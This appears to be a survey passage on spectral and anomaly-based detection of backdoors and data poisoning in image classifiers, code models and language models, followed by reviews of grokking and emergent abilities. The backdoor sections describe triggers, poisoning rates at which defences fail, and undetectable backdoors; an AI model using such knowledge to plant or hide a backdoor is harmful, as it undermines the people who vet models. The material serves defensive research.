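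### When ordinary variation hides the poison

Clean representations vary more in some directions than in others, which the calculation so far ignores. Tran and colleagues published enough numbers for a rough check. Adding backdoored planes to the 5,000 bird images moved the average representation by 6.2. If there were 500 planes, they made up one eleventh of the total, so $\Delta$ has length about $11\times6.2\approx68$ and the spike adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\approx384$.

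Squaring the published singular values and dividing by the number of images gives the largest variance in any direction, which was 285 for the birds alone and 473 with the planes added. The spike accounts for 384 of the 473, which suggests that clean birds have a variance of about 90 along $\Delta$. The top singular vector reveals the poison only if the spike plus this 90 exceeds 285.

With 250 planes and the same $\Delta$, the total would be about 300, which is barely enough. This appears to be the attack on which the defence did worst, missing 57 of the 250 images. With 125 planes the total would be about 200, which is too small, and the top singular vector would instead follow some ordinary difference between birds.

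Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found this kind of failure in experiments. They also used CIFAR-10, with marked trucks labelled as deer. The table gives the share of marked test images that a retrained network put in the attacker's class:

| Poisoned images added | No defence | Top singular vector | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
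| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older defence made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with 250 poisoned images in most of their tests, so the number of poisoned images at which the method fails seems to depend on the attack.

SPECTRE whitens the data, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Suppose clean representations have variance $20\sigma^2$ in one direction and $\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$. Without whitening, the poison produces the top direction only if $\theta$ exceeds 19, which requires a shift of $20\sigma$ at 5% poisoning. After whitening, the threshold shift for 512 dimensions and 5,000 examples is $2.6\sigma$ again.

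However, the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of all the data would give every direction the same variance, including the poisoned one. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which stays close to the clean covariance even if a small fraction of the data is arbitrary. This is guaranteed only if the clean data are Gaussian and the number of examples grows as the square of the dimension. Their representations have 4,096 dimensions, whose square is nearly 17 million, but each label has only about 5,000 examples, so they first reduce the data to the $k$ directions with the most variance, trying values of $k$ up to about 100.

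A fixed $k$ was unreliable. With $k=20$, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. When the algorithm chose the $k$ that made the whitened data most unusual, it removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

In the last step, SPECTRE scores each example using all $k$ directions, with more weight on those that have more variance than whitened clean data should have. The top direction counts $e^4\approx55$ times as much as one with no excess variance. This score is a compromise between the original score, which uses only the top direction, and the length of the whitened vector, which weights every direction equally. It works better than either when the poison affects several directions.

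In the test with 125 marked trucks, the method removed no poisoned images without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Most of the improvement therefore came from estimating the covariance robustly. On another nine attacks, in which the poisoned images looked correctly labelled to a person, SPECTRE removed all the poison in all nine, while filtering by the top singular vector did so in two.

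These results come from small photographs, and the experimenters gave each defence the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would have to guess. *SPECTRE* also gives no proof that the whole procedure works on real representations. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that a defence built on SPECTRE stops a model from learning a backdoor, but only in a simplified setting.

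Spectral signatures pass the relevance and use tests, because researchers have used them to remove hidden triggers from trained networks. They don't yet pass the prediction test, because the check on the birds and planes came after the experiment and neither group calculated beforehand which attacks its defence would catch. An experimenter who plants the poison could easily run such a test by measuring $\Delta$ and the clean covariance, predicting the poisoning rate at which detection should begin, and then varying the rate to check the prediction.

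### Poisoned code

Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code. The models summarized Python functions, and the backdoor made them give a fixed, reassuring summary whenever the trigger was present. The attacks used fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers, which differ in how much they vary between programs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

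Earlier studies of code models mostly used the top ten singular vectors and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 others, varying the number of vectors, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data to remove. The table gives the attack's success rate after the defence, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones:

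| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The defence worked best when there was least poison, the opposite of what we would expect from the threshold. This is probably because every setting in the search removed 10% or 15% of the training data. That is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples in the first column, but at most 1.5 times the number in the last. Also, if the defence removed nine tenths of the poison in the last column, about 1% of the remaining data would still be poisoned, which was enough for a fully successful attack.

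The results for the number of singular vectors fit the theory better. At 1% poisoning, settings with ten or more vectors cut the attack's success rate to 10.8% on average, while settings with one to three left it at 97.8%. A weak spike can rank below several directions of ordinary variation, so a defense that checks only the top few misses it. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer vectors work better at high poisoning rates, but the average success rates at 5% poisoning were 76% and 82%, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

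Le and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring the attack's success, which a defender could not do without knowing the trigger. They suggest a guide that takes less computation, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, which had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success. The share of poison removed, which earlier studies had used, had a correlation of only 0.31. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare defences, but a defender with a suspect data set can't.

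Ordinary differences between programs, such as length, also interfered with detection. The poisoned programs that the defence missed were longer on average than those it caught when the representations came from CodeBERT, and shorter when they came from CodeT5.

Le and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, but only with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 vectors instead of ten lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one. The rate stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were very few test cases.

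### Language models with planted behaviour

For larger language models, researchers have mostly moved from cleaning the training data to checking inputs as they arrive. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to behave differently on certain inputs, and tests ways to detect this behavior from their internal activity. Its detectors include a modified version of the SPECTRE score and the Mahalanobis distance, which is the length of the activation vector after whitening.

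The setting is easier in one respect, because the defender can estimate the clean covariance directly from a set of trusted examples, without a robust estimator. But this requires a trusted set that covers the model's normal behaviour well. Otherwise, harmless but unfamiliar inputs will also get high scores.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses gradients instead of hidden representations. It adapts influence functions to measure how far the trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input. On language models with several types of backdoor, it reports a score consistently above 0.98 for distinguishing triggered inputs from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance. The method did well even in tests where those based on hidden representations failed.

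Its explanation is that the gradients of anomalous inputs concentrate in flat directions of the loss, where changing the weights doesn't affect normal behaviour. This is some evidence that Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, which deletes flat directions, might also weaken backdoors, but a detector's success doesn't show that deleting these directions would remove the backdoor behaviour.

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. This is one reason to study how to remove backdoors without detecting them, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) does.

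### Watching the spectrum as a model writes

Covariance spectra can also help detect hallucination, in which a language model states things that are false or unsupported. As the model writes, *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) collects the activations of several layers for the most recent tokens and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance. It summarizes these in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, classifies the answer as hallucinated or not from the way these numbers change over time.

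On seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack scored between 0.82 and 0.94 at telling factual answers from hallucinated ones. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model it scored 0.89, and the best competing method scored 0.87. On the same model, EigenTrack scored 0.924 at recognizing questions from an unfamiliar field, law, and an older method that had no labelled examples from that field scored 0.921.

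To test hallucination detection, the researchers asked the model one question about each passage and one unrelated question written by another model. They counted answers to the first as factual and answers to the second as hallucinated, and a third model checked the answers. A detector could therefore score well by identifying questions that don't fit the passage, even if it couldn't identify false statements.

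Ettori and colleagues argue that a hallucinating model's activations drift towards pure noise, so they compare the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. But the law describes noise poorly here because it assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens in a text are closely related. The windows are also short. With 50 tokens and 4,096 activations from a single layer, $\gamma$ is about 82, so a direction would need ten times the variance of the noise to produce an outlier. Some of their measurements also fit the explanation badly. Hallucinated answers had larger leading eigenvalues than factual ones, but a drift towards noise should shrink them unless the total variance also rose.

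The distance from the law was still among the most useful of the 22 numbers. It can help a trained classifier even if the law doesn't describe the noise correctly, but then the detection threshold can't be derived from the theory, and the classifier has to learn it from labelled failures. A defender looking for a hidden trigger would have no labelled failures.

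## Abrupt learning in models that can be solved

A sudden new ability, unlike a backdoor, shows up in a model's average score, the kind of quantity that the physicists' methods predict. Theorists have solved the equations of abrupt learning for deep linear networks. They also have two competing explanations of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training set.

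### Plateaus in a deep linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no nonlinear activation function. Such a network can compute only a linear map, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the layers' weight matrices. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable cases to the hydrogen atom in physics.

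Take one hidden layer, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The task then splits into separate modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The strength $s$ of a mode measures how closely the data link the two patterns. Let $a$ be the network's weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and $b$ its weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the product $u = ab$ reaches $s$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, gradient descent gives

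$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

where $u_0$ is the initial value of $u$ and $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big).$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at about $1.04\,\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $3.45\,\tau$. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one is still below 1% of its final strength. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau between them.

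The plateau occurs because the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. While both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but not the rise. For a mode of strength 1 and $u_0 = 0.001$, it takes $2.4\,\tau$ to reach 10% of the final strength and another $2.2\,\tau$ to reach 90%. If $u_0$ is one in a million, the plateau lasts $5.8\,\tau$ and the rise still takes $2.2\,\tau$, so the rise looks steeper on a plot of the whole run.

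Depth strengthens the effect. In the limit of very many layers, the early growth rate is proportional to $u^2$ instead of $u$, and the wait is proportional to $1/u_0$. For the same mode with $u_0 = 0.001$, the wait is then about 75 times as long as the rise.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of linear and nonlinear networks that started from small random weights. The data came from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, though they caution that its success with the nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work used the same dynamics to reproduce how children learn broad categories before finer ones.

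Everything in this model changes continuously. After a time $\tau$, the mode of strength 1 has grown sevenfold, although its squared error has fallen by only 1.3%. The loss would appear to plateau during this time, but tracking the right combination of weights would reveal steady exponential growth.

### Grokking on modular arithmetic

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97, for example, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest.

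Xu (2026) recounts in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that the transformers memorized their training examples within hundreds of steps but needed thousands to generalize. In between, training accuracy was nearly perfect but test accuracy was poor. *ILDR* (2026) notes that researchers have since seen the same pattern in other structured tasks, and that the network's internal representations keep reorganizing after the training loss has flattened. A developer who watched only the training loss would have no reason to expect a change.

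### Grokking as a first-order transition

Compressing water vapour makes droplets form, and for a while vapour and liquid coexist. This is a first-order phase transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that something similar happens among a network's neurons.

In the main model, a teacher function depends on one direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. A student network with one hidden layer learns to match the teacher by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, until its weights reach equilibrium. The order parameter $\Phi$ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. For inputs with $D$ coordinates, the probability of overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-D\,S(\Phi)}$, where $S$ doesn't grow with $D$.

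At first, $S$ is lowest at $\Phi = 0$, where neurons are not aligned with the teacher's direction. It can also have local minima near $\Phi = \pm1$, where they are aligned. If these minima are 0.1 higher than the one at $\Phi = 0$ and $D = 150$, the exponential factor makes alignment about three million times less likely. Aligned neurons become common only when the minima are almost equal in height, and the change is more sudden when $D$ is larger.

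Beyond that point, the two kinds of neuron coexist. Each neuron that aligns reduces the network's remaining error, which weakens the force driving the others to align, much as each droplet that forms lowers the pressure of the remaining vapour. All the neurons align only when there is still more data or still less noise.

For $N$ examples, $n$ neurons and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the transition depends on

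$$g = \frac{N^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 D\,n},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights. The theory puts the critical value at about 30.2. With the values in their experiment ($N=3{,}000$, $D=150$, $n=700$ and $\sigma_a^2=0.0114$), that corresponds to $\sigma^2\approx0.18$.

Rubin and colleagues checked this on ensembles of 200 trained networks at four sizes, the largest with 16 times as many neurons as the smallest. The measured distribution of overlaps was closer to the theoretical one in larger networks. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about the predicted noise level, but the tested levels were 0.05 apart, so the experiment located the threshold only roughly. A fixed kernel would have needed about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

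However, the calculation leaves out the delay that defines grokking, because it assumes practically unlimited data. Training and test error are then the same, and the network never memorizes. To look for the delay, the researchers trained other networks on only 600 examples. When they narrowed the hidden layer from 2,800 neurons to 700, aligned neurons appeared, and the test loss dropped sharply late in training.

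They also solved the equations for modular addition, but compared the solution only with weights that Gromov had found in earlier work. That calculation uses the whole addition table, with no pairs held out, and includes an unusual weight penalty that makes the equations easier to solve. In both models the transition happens as the noise, the width or the amount of data changes. The theory doesn't give the training step at which a particular network will generalize.

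### Grokking as a late escape from the lazy regime

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to slow feature learning. In their account, the network first fits the training set with its initial kernel, as a lazy network does. If that kernel suits the task badly, test error stays high until the features, which change more slowly, have adapted.

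The simplest example has a purely quadratic target that depends on one direction in $D$ dimensions. The initial kernel is biased toward linear functions and needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to learn the target, where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the quadratic term in the activation function. With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, that is 10,000 examples, while a network that learns features needs closer to $D$. Grokking is possible between these two amounts. With too little data the network never generalizes, and with abundant data the test error falls together with the training error.

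Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ made the network lazier and the delay longer, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed the delay. The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay shrinking the weights, but Kumar and colleagues also produced it without weight decay, while the weights grew.

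The two kinds of abrupt learning occur at opposite scales of the initial weights. In a deep linear network, very small weights delay all learning, so training and test error both fall late. In grokking, large weights let the network fit the training set at once with poor features, so only the test error falls late. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) uses simplified linear models to connect the two, and treats grokking as the result of a bad initialization. Making the initial weights smaller relative to the target removes the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing.

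*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a process that quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards the rich one. It cites findings that the transition is later and less sharp without weight decay. If weak weight decay drives the drift, doubling it should roughly halve the delay. Runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) fit this estimate. Networks reached 99% test accuracy after an average of 3,398 steps with a weight decay of 1, and 1,528 steps with a weight decay of 2. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the exact role of the weights' size as still unsettled.

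No published experiment seems to test the two accounts against each other, and both could be right. The lazy-to-rich account has better evidence on the delay, because changing laziness alone lengthens or removes it. Rubin and colleagues instead explain why neurons in the final network divide into two distinct groups. One could train networks at several values of $\alpha$, including some that produce no delay, and check whether the two groups still appear.

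### What would make it a genuine phase transition

A steep learning curve from one network doesn't establish a phase transition, since the deep linear network produces a steep curve without one. Physicists test for a transition by comparing systems of different sizes. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that a finite system has only a pseudo-critical point, where its fluctuations peak. As the system grows, the change at a transition should become steeper, its location should settle, and the peak in fluctuations should keep growing, whereas in a smooth crossover the peak levels off.

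A first-order transition should also show a jump and hysteresis (Yang and Zhong, 2026, *Fixed points and crossovers for the hysteresis scaling of dynamic mean-field models*). Hysteresis means that the switching point depends on the direction of change. Pure water, for instance, can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but ice melts at 0 °C. To test for hysteresis in a network, one could slowly lower the noise until neurons align with the teacher, then raise it and see whether they stay aligned above the noise level at which they first aligned.

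Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the size tests to modular addition. They kept a small transformer fixed and took the modulus $p$ as the size of the system. Their order parameter compares the eigenvalues of the hidden representations' covariance matrix on held-out inputs:

$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the top five directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}.$$

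They trained 50 networks at each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, then repeated the test with six primes up to 397 near the transition. As $p$ grew, $m$ rose more steeply with the fraction of pairs used for training. To locate the transition, they computed a Binder-like ratio,

$$U = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the brackets denote averages over training runs. At a genuine transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at one point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the broad test and 0.42 in the closer one. The peak in the fluctuations also fitted continued growth much better than levelling off. The closer test covered only six sizes, though, and compared growth with just one simple form of levelling off.

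The type of transition remains unclear. For the two largest primes, $U$ became negative, which can be a sign of a first-order transition, but the runs did not divide into two groups. $U$ may have become negative because it depends on where $m$ is zero. In a magnet, symmetry fixes the zero, while here it is simply the point where five directions hold half the variance. If most runs are close to that point and a few are far from it, $U$ can be negative without two phases coexisting.

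| Study | Different system sizes | Coexistence | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Solution smooth at every size | None | None |
| Rubin and colleagues | Four sizes, with a better match to theory as size grew | Yes, among neurons | Not tested |
| Kumar and colleagues | No scaling test | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bi and colleagues | 13 primes, then six near the transition | Not found among runs | Not tested |

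*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but their paper describes no such experiment. They trained each network until it reached equilibrium, which is a way to avoid hysteresis.

### Can anyone see it coming?

For a deep linear network, the time of each jump can be calculated before training begins, because the strengths $s$ in the formula for $t_{1/2}$ come from the data. For grokking, Kumar and colleagues say they can't sharply predict the training time. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outliers in the distribution of weights, and Göring and colleagues link the start of feature learning to an outlier eigenvalue in the matrix of overlaps between neurons. Both theories describe networks that have settled into equilibrium, so they don't predict how many steps remain once an outlier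 appears.

Xu tested a warning signal during training. Take one gradient step on a batch $A$ and then one on a batch $B$, and compare the result with taking them in the opposite order:

$$\text{defect} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta\,g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta\,g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches. The order of the batches matters only if the first step changes the second gradient, so the defect measures curvature, and the Hessian need not be computed. Xu counted a warning when the defect exceeded both ten times its starting value and a fixed minimum.

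One task was SCAN, in which the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 runs generalized, and in 11 of those 12 the warning came before generalization. The other task was to track how deeply brackets are nested, and the warning came before generalization in all 15 runs that generalized. A different signal, the share of the weights' movement that lay along a single direction, was less reliable. It started to fall before generalization on the bracket task and on modular arithmetic, but only afterwards on SCAN.

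The defect gives a poor estimate of when a network will generalize. Xu reports that at slow learning rates, the warning came with 90–97% of the steps to generalization still remaining. A warning at step 1,000 would mean generalization anywhere from step 10,000 to about step 33,000. Xu also fitted a formula to the SCAN runs that gives the lead time, the number of steps between the warning and generalization, as $0.149\,t^{1.18}$ for a network that generalizes at step $t$. For the slowest run, which generalized at about 115,000 steps, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run.

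Only one run on each task failed to generalize, so these runs also can't be used to estimate how often the defect gives a false alarm by rising when no jump follows. Interventions give some evidence that the link between the defect and generalization isn't a coincidence. Changes that increased the defect made generalization about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on the bracket task, though they had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks.

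Measuring the defect requires only training batches, so a developer could do it without knowing which ability to test for. But they could not tell from the defect what the model was about to learn. The largest network in Xu's experiments had about 1.5 million parameters.

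## Emergent abilities of language models and the phase-transition claim

GPT-3 has over 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in Xu's experiments, and theorists cannot solve the equations that describe its learning. The claim that models of this size also change abruptly comes from their test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It describes the typical pattern as a phase transition, in which scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above chance once scale passes a threshold.

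On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2\times10^{22}$ training operations. Google's LaMDA models also scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

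A language model's failure at a task can mislead researchers about whether larger models will also fail. In the Word in Context task, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when the prompt contained one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was at fault. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

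The number of parameters at which an ability appears varies between models, though. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed at chance, perhaps because PaLM's training data were better. A phase transition under fixed conditions happens at a fixed value of its control parameter, as when pure water at sea level boils at 100°C, so the number of parameters is a poor candidate for that role.

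The definition also doesn't require a sudden change, since an ability that improved gradually with size could satisfy it. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) reviews the concept across the sciences and defines an emergent property only as one that a system has and its parts lack. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether emergence must also be discontinuous or unpredictable.

### How scoring can create a jump

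A reply came in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They argue that models improve smoothly and that harsh scoring creates the jumps. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and that its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L, \qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens} = L(1-p).$$

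For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect ten-token answers rises from about 11% to about 60%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

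Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. The jumps also disappeared under the original scoring once the test had enough questions to show that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

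They then examined jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92% of these jumps occurred under two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps would occur under them anyway.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability while their scores were still near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps in performance, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

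But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24%, one wrong option 26% and the other two 25% each gets no credit, but it gets full credit if two percentage points move from the most likely option to the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, its jumps on such tasks disappeared. Quanta Magazine reported, however, that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

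### Plotting ability against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and mathematical word problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

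The type of scoring doesn't easily explain this difference, because RACE, a reading test, is also multiple-choice, and its scores improved from the start. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option, and it too rose only below the threshold.

The Brier score did improve earlier, but they point out that it can do so without any gain in ability. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it gives every option 25%, the score falls to 0.75, which counts as an improvement, although the model still has no information about the answer. The smooth curve for LaMDA could therefore partly reflect less confident guessing.

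These results support a threshold but don't clearly show a phase transition. Scores climb gradually rather than jump as the loss falls below 2.2. A phase transition should also become steeper in larger systems, but models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve. Du and colleagues found the 2.2 threshold by inspecting the scores, and it depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it can't be applied directly to another developer's model.

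Depth can also impose a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task for which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty, and presents this requirement as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. Changing the metric doesn't remove the requirement, but a language model may get around it by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through its layers.

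Part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt under one metric and continuous under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Abrupt learning is compatible with a smooth loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, supposes that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes the model's three hypotheses: networks learn discrete computations that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often they use each one falls as a power law.

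Suppose that predictions need quantum $k$ with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, and that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a remaining loss proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

If each quantum uses a fixed number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size, so the loss falls as a power law in size. With $a=1$, learning the hundredth quantum lowers the remaining loss by about 1%, too little to notice on a plot. But on a test that depends only on that quantum, the model goes from failure to success.

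The smooth curve follows mathematically from the hypotheses, but real networks may not satisfy them. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a language model by clustering its behaviour into coherent skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), their theory accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

The theory could also forecast abilities if we had a ranked list of the quanta that future models will learn. For example, if the hundredth quantum appears at 1 billion parameters, the thousandth should appear at 10 billion. But nobody has such a list, and clustering can find a quantum only in a model that has already learned it.

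Researchers have found some of the hidden jumps in real training runs. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who found from checkpoints that models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A developer could use this order to get early warning of a dangerous skill by testing for its components.

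### Percolation on a graph of concepts

Percolation theory describes how scattered links join into one large network. Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer's learning to percolation on a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of nodes and links only between nodes of different kinds. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, describe the comparison as an analogy that gives a framework for predicting emergence, and say that Lubana and colleagues distinguish emergence from grokking.

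Suppose there are 900 objects and 400 properties, and a random share $q$ of the 360,000 possible links between them is present. An object then has about $400q$ properties, and each property leads to about $900q$ objects, so the number of objects reached from a starting object multiplies by about $360{,}000\,q^2$ at each step. This factor reaches 1 at $q = 1/600$, when 600 links are present. Below that point the links form small, separate clusters, and above it a single cluster spreads through much of the graph.

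With $m$ objects and $n$ properties, the threshold is $q = 1/\sqrt{mn}$, so four times as many properties should halve the share of links needed. This formula is exact for very large random graphs, but applying it to a neural network is an analogy. Lubana and colleagues trained their transformers on a formal language whose rules they chose. Forecasting an ability of a commercial language model would require a similar graph for internet text, and nobody has such a graph.

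### Transformers as magnets

Sun and Haghighat compare a transformer to the O(N) model of magnetism, in which each site of a grid holds an arrow with $N$ components and neighbouring arrows tend to line up. Tokens correspond to the arrows, and attention to the forces between them. For a text of $L$ tokens with vectors $t_1,\dots,t_L$, the energy is

$$E = -\frac1L\sum_{i,j} t_i\cdot t_j .$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the reported energies are negative, and without the sign they could not be.)

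Sun and Haghighat had six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, write 1,024 tokens at a time at different sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. At about 1.2, the output of every model turned into nonsense. Above that, the energy fell again in models with up to 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7 billion or more. They conclude that only the larger models can recognize their own output as nonsense, and they call this an emergent ability.

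The measurement doesn't establish this. The energy is low whenever a text's token vectors point in similar directions, and the experiment didn't test whether any model could tell sense from nonsense. The models also differ in more than size. The three smaller ones use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, while the three larger ones use separate sets, which could affect the energy.

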